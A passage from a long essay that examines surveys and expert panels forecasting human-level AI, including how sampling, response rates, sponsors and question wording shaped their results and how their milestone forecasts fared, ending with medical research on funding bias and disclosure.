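|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

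The median year for an even chance is 2040 overall and in the AGI conference group, but 2048 or 2050 in the other three groups. People from the AGI conferences were 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Weighting each group's median by the number of people invited gives an average of about 2048. An average of medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the AGI group's higher response rate made the overall median several years earlier.

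Müller and Bostrom calculated the median year for a 90% chance, 2075, without the 28 respondents who answered "never." Including them would make it later. Only seven people answered "never" for an even chance, so including them would hardly change that median.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to answer. Of the three who did, two gave earlier dates than their group's median and one gave a later date. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they found no support for the worry. But the other 25 still didn't answer, and a sceptic as firm as Dreyfus would be among the least likely to respond.

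The organizers, Müller and Bostrom, also had a cause. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity, and they told invitees that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. They recruited the first two groups from conferences they had organized or hosted, so the members of those groups knew who was asking. The paper ends by calling for more research into the dangers of advanced AI. Early dates and a high chance of disaster both strengthen the case for that research, although there is no sign that Müller and Bostrom adjusted anything to get them.

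### A panel from a business publisher

For *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, Emerj, which mostly publishes research on how businesses use AI, interviewed 32 AI researchers with PhDs. It asked them about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which computer intelligence would surpass human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. Of the respondents, 45% expected it before 2060, 34% expected it after 2060, and 21% thought it would probably never happen. Emerj doesn't say how it chose the researchers or how many refused.

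The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 29, but not out of 32, so three of the researchers may not have answered this question. The most popular answer was 2036 to 2060, with 24%, and "likely never" came second with 21%. If there were 29 answers, that is seven people against six, and one different answer could have produced a tie.

Emerj acknowledges that people who expect the singularity soon may have been more likely to reply. It also finds its panel more optimistic than Müller and Bostrom's, but this comparison rests partly on a mistake. Emerj writes that half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw a 90% likelihood of AGI arriving only after 2075, but half of those who named a year actually saw a 90% likelihood of it arriving by 2075.

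### Do people join a field because they expect it to succeed?

Suppose five students expect human-level AI in 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, and only the two who expect it soonest decide to work on it. The average forecast within the field is then 2035, compared with 2050 for the whole group, even if all five are equally well informed.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field, and that the most hopeful of them are more likely to specialize in AGI. Both groups' forecasts would then be too early, the AGI researchers' more so. The argument applies only to the extent that forecasts depend on personal judgement rather than an explicit procedure that others can check.

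*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, used a collection of public statements about when human-level AI will arrive. In statements made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that selection could be biasing the AGI researchers' forecasts by up to about two decades.

This is little evidence for so large a correction, since the two medians come from 13 AGI researchers and 16 others (AI Impacts, 2015). The statements also needed interpretation. For example, someone who said that AI would obviously exist before the year 3000 would count as predicting 3000. AI Impacts also had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their statements earlier than the others. If they had spoken five years earlier on average, the difference in how far ahead the two groups placed AI would be 13 years rather than 18.

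The gap differs in other comparisons. It was ten years between the AGI group and the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and 31 years (2031 against 2062) in a set of interviews that partly overlaps with the public statements. It is also uncertain whether AI researchers in general expect human-level AI sooner than outsiders do. The median for people outside the field was 2101, but it came from only six people, and an Oxford survey found little difference between computer scientists and other academics.

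Measuring the gap exactly wouldn't show what caused it. If all five students had entered the field and then learned something that brought each forecast forward by 15 years, their average would also be 2035. The gap between insiders and outsiders would be the same, but the insiders would be right. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation, and treats the two decades as a probable upper limit on the bias. The same problem came up with drug companies and the doctors they pay, where selection and influence could produce identical panels.

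### Employers and outlook

A clearer test is to compare people in the same field who have different employers. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) did this in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a study for Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell AI. Their study is the most direct evidence available on how AI experts' outlook varies by employer.

Pew compiled its list of experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, ranging from NeurIPS, a leading research conference, to trade events and meetings on ethics and public policy. It identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, found email addresses for 7,933 of them, and received 1,013 usable responses between August and October 2024, a response rate of 12%. The first invitations drew very few responses, so Pew rewrote them to stress the importance of the topic and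 offered a $25 gift card. Pew didn't weight the results because nobody knows the make-up of the profession, and it says they represent only the people who responded.

The experts were far more hopeful than the public, which Pew surveyed separately through a randomly recruited panel of 5,410 adults. Fifty-six percent of experts and 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was wider on how people do their jobs (73% against 23%). It nearly disappeared on elections, where only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect.

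About two-thirds of the experts worked at universities and a fifth at private companies.

| View | Company experts | University experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 63% | 55% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 54% | 45% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 80% | 75% | 24% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | 59% |

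Company experts were only a little more positive about the benefits of AI than university experts. With roughly 210 people in one group and 670 in the other, differences of about 7 points could arise by chance. The first two gaps are barely larger than that, and the third is not. The ratio of 63% to 55% is about 1.15, almost the same as the 1.14 for drug committee members with and without financial conflicts. If Pew had surveyed only company staff, it would have found 63% instead of 56%.

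Working for a company can't explain most of the difference between experts and the public, since university experts were 38 points more positive than the public about AI's effect on the country. University experts also have reasons to be hopeful about AI, because their grants and careers depend on it.

Experts' answers varied much more by employer when the question was about companies. On whether companies would act responsibly, university experts gave nearly the same answer as the public, and company experts differed from both by about 20 points. People who trust companies may be more willing to work for them, or people may come to trust companies after joining them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

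Differences between men and women can be larger than those related to employers. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. Men made up 74% of the sample and women 21%. An equal split would have lowered the overall result to about 50%, so the share of women on a panel can matter about as much as the share of company staff.

Pew didn't ask when human-level AI would arrive, but it did ask whether AI would be able to think for itself within 20 years. Forty percent of the public thought it probably would, while 48% of the experts thought it unlikely. The experts were more optimistic than the public about AI's benefits but, at least on this question, less inclined to make early forecasts.

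### What people with a stake expect now

The predicted dates have moved much closer since then. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that in 2026 Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Legg, another founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. "Minimal AGI" seems to be a lower bar than Hassabis's AGI, so the two forecasts don't necessarily conflict.

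Their company has taken the same position in public. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a new body that will study what should follow AGI, including how to give everyone a stake in the growth it brings. Google sells AI and spends heavily on data centres, so it benefits if investors and recruits believe AGI is near.

The AI Futures Project has a different interest. This small research group wrote "AI 2027", a scenario of very fast and dangerous progress, and early dates make its warnings more urgent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They now see a 35–65% chance that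 AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Selection affects the forecasts in both places. Hardly anyone would found a company to build AGI, or write scenarios about its arrival in 2027, if they thought it was a century away. People who expect it that late also have less reason to say anything about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest may leave it out. AI Impacts estimated that, for this and similar reasons, public statements gave median dates up to a decade earlier than surveys did.

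### Why adding two decades is a poor correction

Applying the old correction in full would add about 20 years to each of these forecasts, moving Hassabis's date to 2048 or 2049 and the AI Futures Project's to 2047. According to AI Impacts, 2047 was also the median date for an even chance of human-level AI in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The correction would in effect replace current forecasts with what researchers thought three years ago.

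It also treats a gap between long-range forecasts as a fixed number of years. If the statements behind it date from about 2008 on average, AGI researchers were forecasting 25 years ahead and other AI researchers 43, or 1.7 times as far. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by 1.7 gives a date of 2030 or 2031. There is no strong reason to prefer a ratio to a difference, but the choice changes the answer by almost two decades, and the 29 statements are too few and too old to show which is better.

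The forecasters also have more evidence than their predecessors. In 2009 nobody could point to a machine that was close to doing a scientist's work. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The estimate still involves judgement and could be wrong, but other people can look for the same effect elsewhere.

Events have moved faster than the early panels expected. Müller and Bostrom report that the Washington panel's median date for an even chance of Nobel-quality research by AI was 2045. In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies,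 so the machines aren't yet doing a scientist's whole job. Even so, 2045 now looks too late for that milestone, and adding two decades would have made it 2065. AGI researchers in 2009 seem to have differed from their colleagues at least partly because they had more insight.

The dates in current forecasts could still be too early. An AI that can prove theorems can't necessarily do most human jobs. The AI Futures Project also recently moved its dates by about two years in a single update, which is a reason not to treat any of the forecasts as settled.

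An early forecast also doesn't imply that the forecaster expects AI to benefit people. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI group gave the earliest dates and also the highest average probability of an existential catastrophe, at 24%. The most cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence ten years later and put that risk at 8%. The AI Futures Project, too, forecasts an early arrival and fears the consequences.

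Mills's *AGI-11 survey* describes a poll of 60 people who attended a 2011 AGI conference, out of more than 200 who registered. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% said it would be a net benefit to humanity. But they could only answer "true" or "false", which can hide doubt. Someone who saw a 55% chance of a good result and a 45% chance of a disaster could honestly have chosen "true". A year later, the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey could divide its answer among five outcomes, and it gave good ones an average probability of only 53%.

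The evidence on benefits so far is also much weaker than the evidence on capability. The share of McKinsey's respondents who credited AI with any profit hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, while AI systems improved quickly. Pew's experts predicted AI's effect on the United States over 20 years, so their optimism will remain largely untested until the 2040s, even if Hassabis and Legg are right about when human-level AI will arrive.

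## Large surveys of AI researchers and how their forecasts fared

When 21 people at a conference forecast human-level AI, nobody can tell how much the result depends on who attended. The obvious remedy is to contact everyone in a profession. AI Impacts has done roughly this with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The most commonly quoted figures come from the 2023 round. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer criticism of the survey, still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

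### Twenty thousand invitations

The sampling frame for the 2023 survey was everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked.

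According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the team first offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. Those offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey typically took 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI's dangers. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had mentioned Bostrom's book on superintelligence in theirs.

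O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers in a similar way to AI Impacts. They got about 4,250 answers, 53% more than AI Impacts did, but their response rate was only 4%. According to Grace, who runs the AI Impacts survey and so isn't neutral, they chose the population themselves without making clear how, didn't report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. A low response rate doesn't show that the answers were biased, but AI Impacts did at least look for bias in its own sample.

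### The 85% who didn't answer

The team looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Women were 66% as likely to answer as the average invitee, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people working in industry were 61% as likely.

These differences affect the results only if the groups disagree, and they mostly agreed. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, 5%. Industry researchers gave a slightly higher median probability of an extremely good outcome, 12.75% against 10% for academics. Pew's study found a similar small gap between company and university experts.

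Forecasts differed most clearly by region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others, but researchers in this group were 84% as likely as average to take part. They made up about 39% of those who answered the question and would have made up about 46% at an average response rate. That larger share would make the overall forecast less than a year earlier.

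None of this measures the opinions of people who did not respond. A sceptic who deletes surveys about the future of AI may have the same job, region and citation count as a colleague who fills them in. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to say why they had declined. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

Critics have worried most about the survey's results on human extinction. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the median among all researchers could be lower. Grace checked this by looking only at respondents who had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a little" or "very little" (for example, "I can't remember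 thinking about this"). Their median was also 5%.

This is a good test, because people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey in order to promote their view of it. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, so having too many of them could raise the average, but it can't explain the 5%. (One table in the paper suggests a much bigger difference. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The next table puts the same group's median at 5%, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.)

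The check also raises the doubt that someone who has barely thought about a risk may write 5% as a way of saying "small". In an experiment by another team, college graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a person who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, and that nobody else seems to have found such an extreme effect. That is a reasonable defence of the 5% as a report of what people think, but it doesn't show that they had considered the question carefully.

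Different wordings of the survey's question about risk also produced slightly contradictory answers. One group estimated the risk from "future AI advances" in general and gave a median of 5%. Another group gave a median of 10% for the risk from humans being unable to control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

### All tasks or all jobs

Contradictions in the forecasts of human-level AI are much larger. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were supposed to estimate when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it.

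In every round, the forecasts for when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every job have been many decades apart. This is inconsistent because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

| Year with an even chance that machines can do | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
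| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why people asked about occupations gave later dates than people asked about tasks. Those asked about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

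The researchers also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time left to reach that level would be 19 years. That is close to the 24 years forecast for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations, although human-level performance in half the areas of AI research wouldn't necessarily mean human-level performance at everything.

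A second framing effect came from the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while the other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years ahead. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. For all tasks, the first group's median was a 50% chance within 20 years, while the second group's was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. For all occupations, the first group's median was a 50% chance within 70 years, while the second group's was 10% within 50 years.

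AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, with more than 800 in each group for the question about tasks, so the groups must have held much the same views. But when Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the chance of machines doing every task reached 50% in 2040 for one version and in 2057 for the other. A better sample would not have removed this gap. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions because they didn't know which was more accurate.

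AI Impacts published both the forecast for tasks (2047) and the one for occupations (2116), but Adamczewski found that people had reported the tasks forecast far more widely. Adamczewski's analysis combines the two questions and uses the median forecast, where the original paper used the average. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Some retellings also make the gap look less odd than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mentions the 69 years but describes the earlier milestone as AI that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That is close to Müller and Bostrom's definition and a lower bar than doing every task, so a later date for full automation would be less surprising.

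### Which milestones came early

The survey also includes dozens of narrower milestones. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked 32 of them after six and a half years. The researchers' forecasts implied that about nine should have happened, and Levermore judged that ten had. AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

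Levermore calculated a Brier score for the forecasts, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of Levermore's analysis. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long.

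The researchers' score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because giving each of the 32 milestones a 31% chance would have earned the same score. Choosing 31%, though, would have required knowing in advance how many milestones AI would reach. The researchers got that number nearly right but were less good at picking which milestones. Levermore's method also worsened their score by rounding many of their probabilities down.

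The forecasts have fared worse since then, mainly because of mathematics. The 2016 dates in the table are from Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which also gives the dates for the first three milestones reached.

| Milestone | Even chance, 2016 survey | Even chance, 2023 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into groups | 2020 or 2021 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Build a 3D model of a scene from a short video | 2026 | By 2033 | 2021 |
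| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 2026 | By 2033 | 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for mathematics students | 2051 | By 2033 | 2026 at the latest |
| Routinely find and prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2066 | 2045 | Arguably 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 | 2026, on a loose reading |

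The first three rows show that the 2023 survey included milestones AI had probably passed already. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* complained that the 2022 round had the same fault, and that its respondents had put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months. The format is partly responsible, because respondents can't give a date in the past. If some of them doubt that AI has reached a milestone, the combined date has to be in the future.

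The result in the last row depends on the milestone's exact wording, which was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and solve one "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, but humans guided the AI systems that helped to prove it, so the proof doesn't strictly meet the condition.

The forecast still seems far too late, because the list could include many problems less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, and the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try. It is hard to believe that systems which contributed to that proof in 2026 are 24 years away from solving any long-standing problem on their own.

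The milestone about theorems is strict in a different way, because the AI has to choose what to prove and do so routinely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a January 2026 forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the forecaster decided that the forecast had clearly failed, but then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous. Even if AI takes a few more years to meet the survey's definition, the survey's forecast of 2045 will have been much too late.

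Some forecasts were too early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022 and to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023. By Asterisk's count, neither had happened by 2023. The 2023 respondents expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch and fine-tune a language model unaided, and coding agents can now do both. The forecasts for everyday office work and software were therefore fairly good, while those for research, at least in mathematics, were decades too late.

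Better sampling therefore didn't produce better forecasts here. The survey's date for publishable theorems was 2045, the same date the Washington panel had given 14 years earlier for Nobel-quality research, which should be harder. A good sample accurately shows what AI researchers believe, but they can all share the same mistaken belief.

A less carefully chosen sample may produce better forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website with no sampling frame, had a median date of 2039 for artificial general intelligence in 2023, eight years before the survey's date for all tasks. By 2025, its date had moved to 2031. It is too soon to score either forecast, and the definitions differ. People who expect human-level AI soon aren't necessarily better forecasters in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence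 by 2030 did about as well as the rest at making predictions for 2025.

### The charge that the survey pleases its funders

No company pays for the AI Impacts survey. Its 2023 funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both support work on the dangers of advanced AI, so some critics suspect that AI Impacts adjusts the survey to get early dates for advanced AI and a high risk of extinction.

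The first of Grace's two replies is that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone. This isn't very reassuring, since the money may be easy to find because funders like the results or chose researchers who already shared their concerns.

The second reply is that much of the money goes to respondents. Grace says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then put bias back in out of obligation to the funders. This is more convincing, but it addresses only who answers, and the funders' concerns could still affect what AI Impacts asks. Everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, while a software company might have asked about productivity.

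Outsiders can check much of AI Impacts' survey work. AI Impacts registered its analysis plan in advance, has kept most questions almost unchanged since 2016, and has published the anonymized answers. Adamczewski used those answers to calculate a date 26 years later than the widely cited one, and AI Impacts published his analysis on its website.

The scores are also evidence against the charge. If a wish for early dates had distorted the forecasts, AI should have reached the milestones later than the survey predicted, but in mathematics it reached them decades earlier. The results on extinction can't be scored this way, so the best evidence there is still the 5% from people who had hardly thought about the subject.

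### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer new sets of questions over time. Most of the questions have outcomes that anyone can check later. The institute compares the forecasts of technical and non-technical experts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

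A survey that opened on 20 April 2026 asked about a benchmark from METR, an organization that measures AI by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks it can complete. At the time, the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts.

| Group | Task length at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of eight-hour tasks at 80% success |
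|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about the next eight months but were up to nine years apart on the later milestone. The experts' short-range forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, well before the date they gave, so they must have either expected progress to slow sharply or not compared their two answers. The superforecasters' date was closer to what their own short-range forecast implied.

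Such forecasts can go out of date before a survey is finished. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark, so late respondents could know more than early ones. Similarly, the Planned Obsolescence forecaster's January prediction about task length already looked too cautious by early March. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the experts' forecast of 2030 looks late.

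In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, a group of superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%, so the superforecasters' earlier date doesn't mean they are more worried. According to the 2026 review of forecasting, the median forecast of the panel's experts is that AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

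The institute's most criticized question offered three scenarios of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It could also make a three-minute song as good as one from a major label, and robots could unload the dishwasher in some modern homes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest option assumed a lot of progress. People who expected AI to stall had no matching scenario to choose, and the options could have raised respondents' idea of normal progress.

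A co-author of the report replied that respondents had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some panel members had even said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. This answers the complaint about the missing option, but not the complaint about the effect on people's expectations. To measure that effect, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios, as AI Impacts does with its question wordings.

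A second criticism concerned the institute's announcement that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back in 2030. Someone certain of moderate progress could still have answered 23% for the rapid scenario if they expected that share of the panel to choose it. In response, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

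The critic's claim that the slow scenario was too ambitious now looks weaker, at least for research. In that scenario, AI would still "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems" at the end of 2030, but by late 2026 it was already doing better than that in mathematics. The critic may still be right about robots. The scenario has them doing chores in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect such robots until mid-2032.

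## How much to discount a sponsored result

A reader who knows that an AI vendor paid for a survey still has to decide how much to discount its results. Medical researchers have argued over a similar problem for years. Cochrane's reviewers rate every trial they use for risk of bias, but their form has no item for who funded the trial.

### Should the funder count against a study?

The form in use in 2013 listed six sources of bias. For each one, reviewers described what had happened in the trial and judged the risk low, high or unclear. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote Cochrane's reviews of industry sponsorship, argued that year that funding should be a standard item. Comparisons of sponsored studies with others had repeatedly shown a bias. In Bero's view, people who want to leave funding out assume that reviewers can identify every mechanism of bias, measure each one perfectly and allow for it in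 their calculations. But a bias can be corrected without knowing its mechanism, just as the owner of a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many can subtract two kilos without knowing why.

Jonathan Sterne (2013) argued the opposite in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*. Company trials are usually run by skilled professionals who follow detailed procedures, and Sterne saw little evidence that their methods were worse or that fraud was more common. The problems are mainly unreported results and the choice of comparison drug. Suppose a company runs ten sound trials of a drug and publishes only the five that went well. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials, will exaggerate the benefit, and marking down the five published trials won't recover the missing results. Sterne thinks this almost certainly happened with the flu drug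 Tamiflu, so he would judge the meta-analysis rather than each trial.

Sterne's main example is the painkiller Vioxx. Its maker, Merck, paid for a large trial published in 2000, and all 13 principal authors either worked for Merck or had financial ties to it. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications than patients on an older painkiller, naproxen, but five times the risk of a heart attack (95% interval 1.7 to 14.5). The paper suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial showed an increased risk. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken the drug. According to Sterne, the results had been "staring the scientific community in the face". A reader who discounted the trial because Merck paid for it would have given less weight to the data that revealed the danger.

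Sterne wants reviewers to report conflicts of interest as part of the context, and to search particularly hard for missing results when most of the evidence comes from one company. The disagreement is about whether funding should also lower a trial's own score.

Bero and Sterne can both use Cochrane's finding that sponsored studies are about a quarter more likely to report favourable results, for reasons the standard checks can't explain. Bero takes it to show that funding adds information. Sterne can reply that the checks examine single trials, while the cause lies outside them. Oostrom's comparison of trials that tested the same pairs of drugs is more useful for deciding between the two views. Most of the sponsors' advantage there came from unpublished trials, which supports Sterne, but those trials didn't account for all of it. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists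 the five kinds of bias covered by Cochrane's revised form, and funding isn't one of them.

Bero's argument is stronger for AI surveys than for drug trials. Sterne's remedy is to search trial registers, study plans and regulators' files for missing results, but nobody has to register a commercial survey, so there is usually nothing to search. Often the questionnaire isn't public either. When readers can't check the methods, the sponsor's interest and record are the best evidence they have left. Readers who can check the methods should correct the particular faults they find, and not discount the result again for the same faults because of who paid.

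### How readers react to a sponsor's name

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed a national sample of American physicians summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, randomly varying how rigorous each trial was and what its summary disclosed about funding (Medical Xpress, 2012). The physicians trusted a trial less if industry had paid for it, and their trust fell about as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

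The physicians' reaction is easier to defend if Sterne is right about where the problem lies. A rigorous method protects against faults inside a trial, but a company can leave a rigorous trial unpublished as easily as a weak one. Still, a company gains less by choosing which large trials to publish, so large trials probably deserve a smaller discount.

Two other experiments found hardly any reaction. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave each of 354 French family doctors a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials with favourable conclusions. Naming the funder raised the doctors' average confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while naming both the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.4. Chance could explain either difference, though the study was only large enough to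 detect a big effect.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of an invented trial. The average rating was 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't. On average, the same psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence study results at 8.0 out of 10, but they didn't apply this belief to the trial they were rating.

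In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) estimate that economists and the American public value an economics paper with a conflict of interest at 61% of one without. According to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*, trust fell by about half when the organization that supplied the data had the right to review the results, and rose by 12% when it had waived that right. By this standard, Forrester's practice of showing sponsors a draft should considerably reduce trust in its studies, even though Forrester keeps editorial control.

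Researchers seem to apply a discount in their own work too. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that when changes in medical journals' rules led an author to disclose a conflict, other researchers then cited that author's earlier article less.

Readers' discounts therefore range from nothing to about a half, and these experiments didn't test whether the discounts matched the size of the bias.

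### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure can also change what the sponsor does. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to its value. Other students, the advisers, examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, others if it was too high. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the averages for six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

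| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

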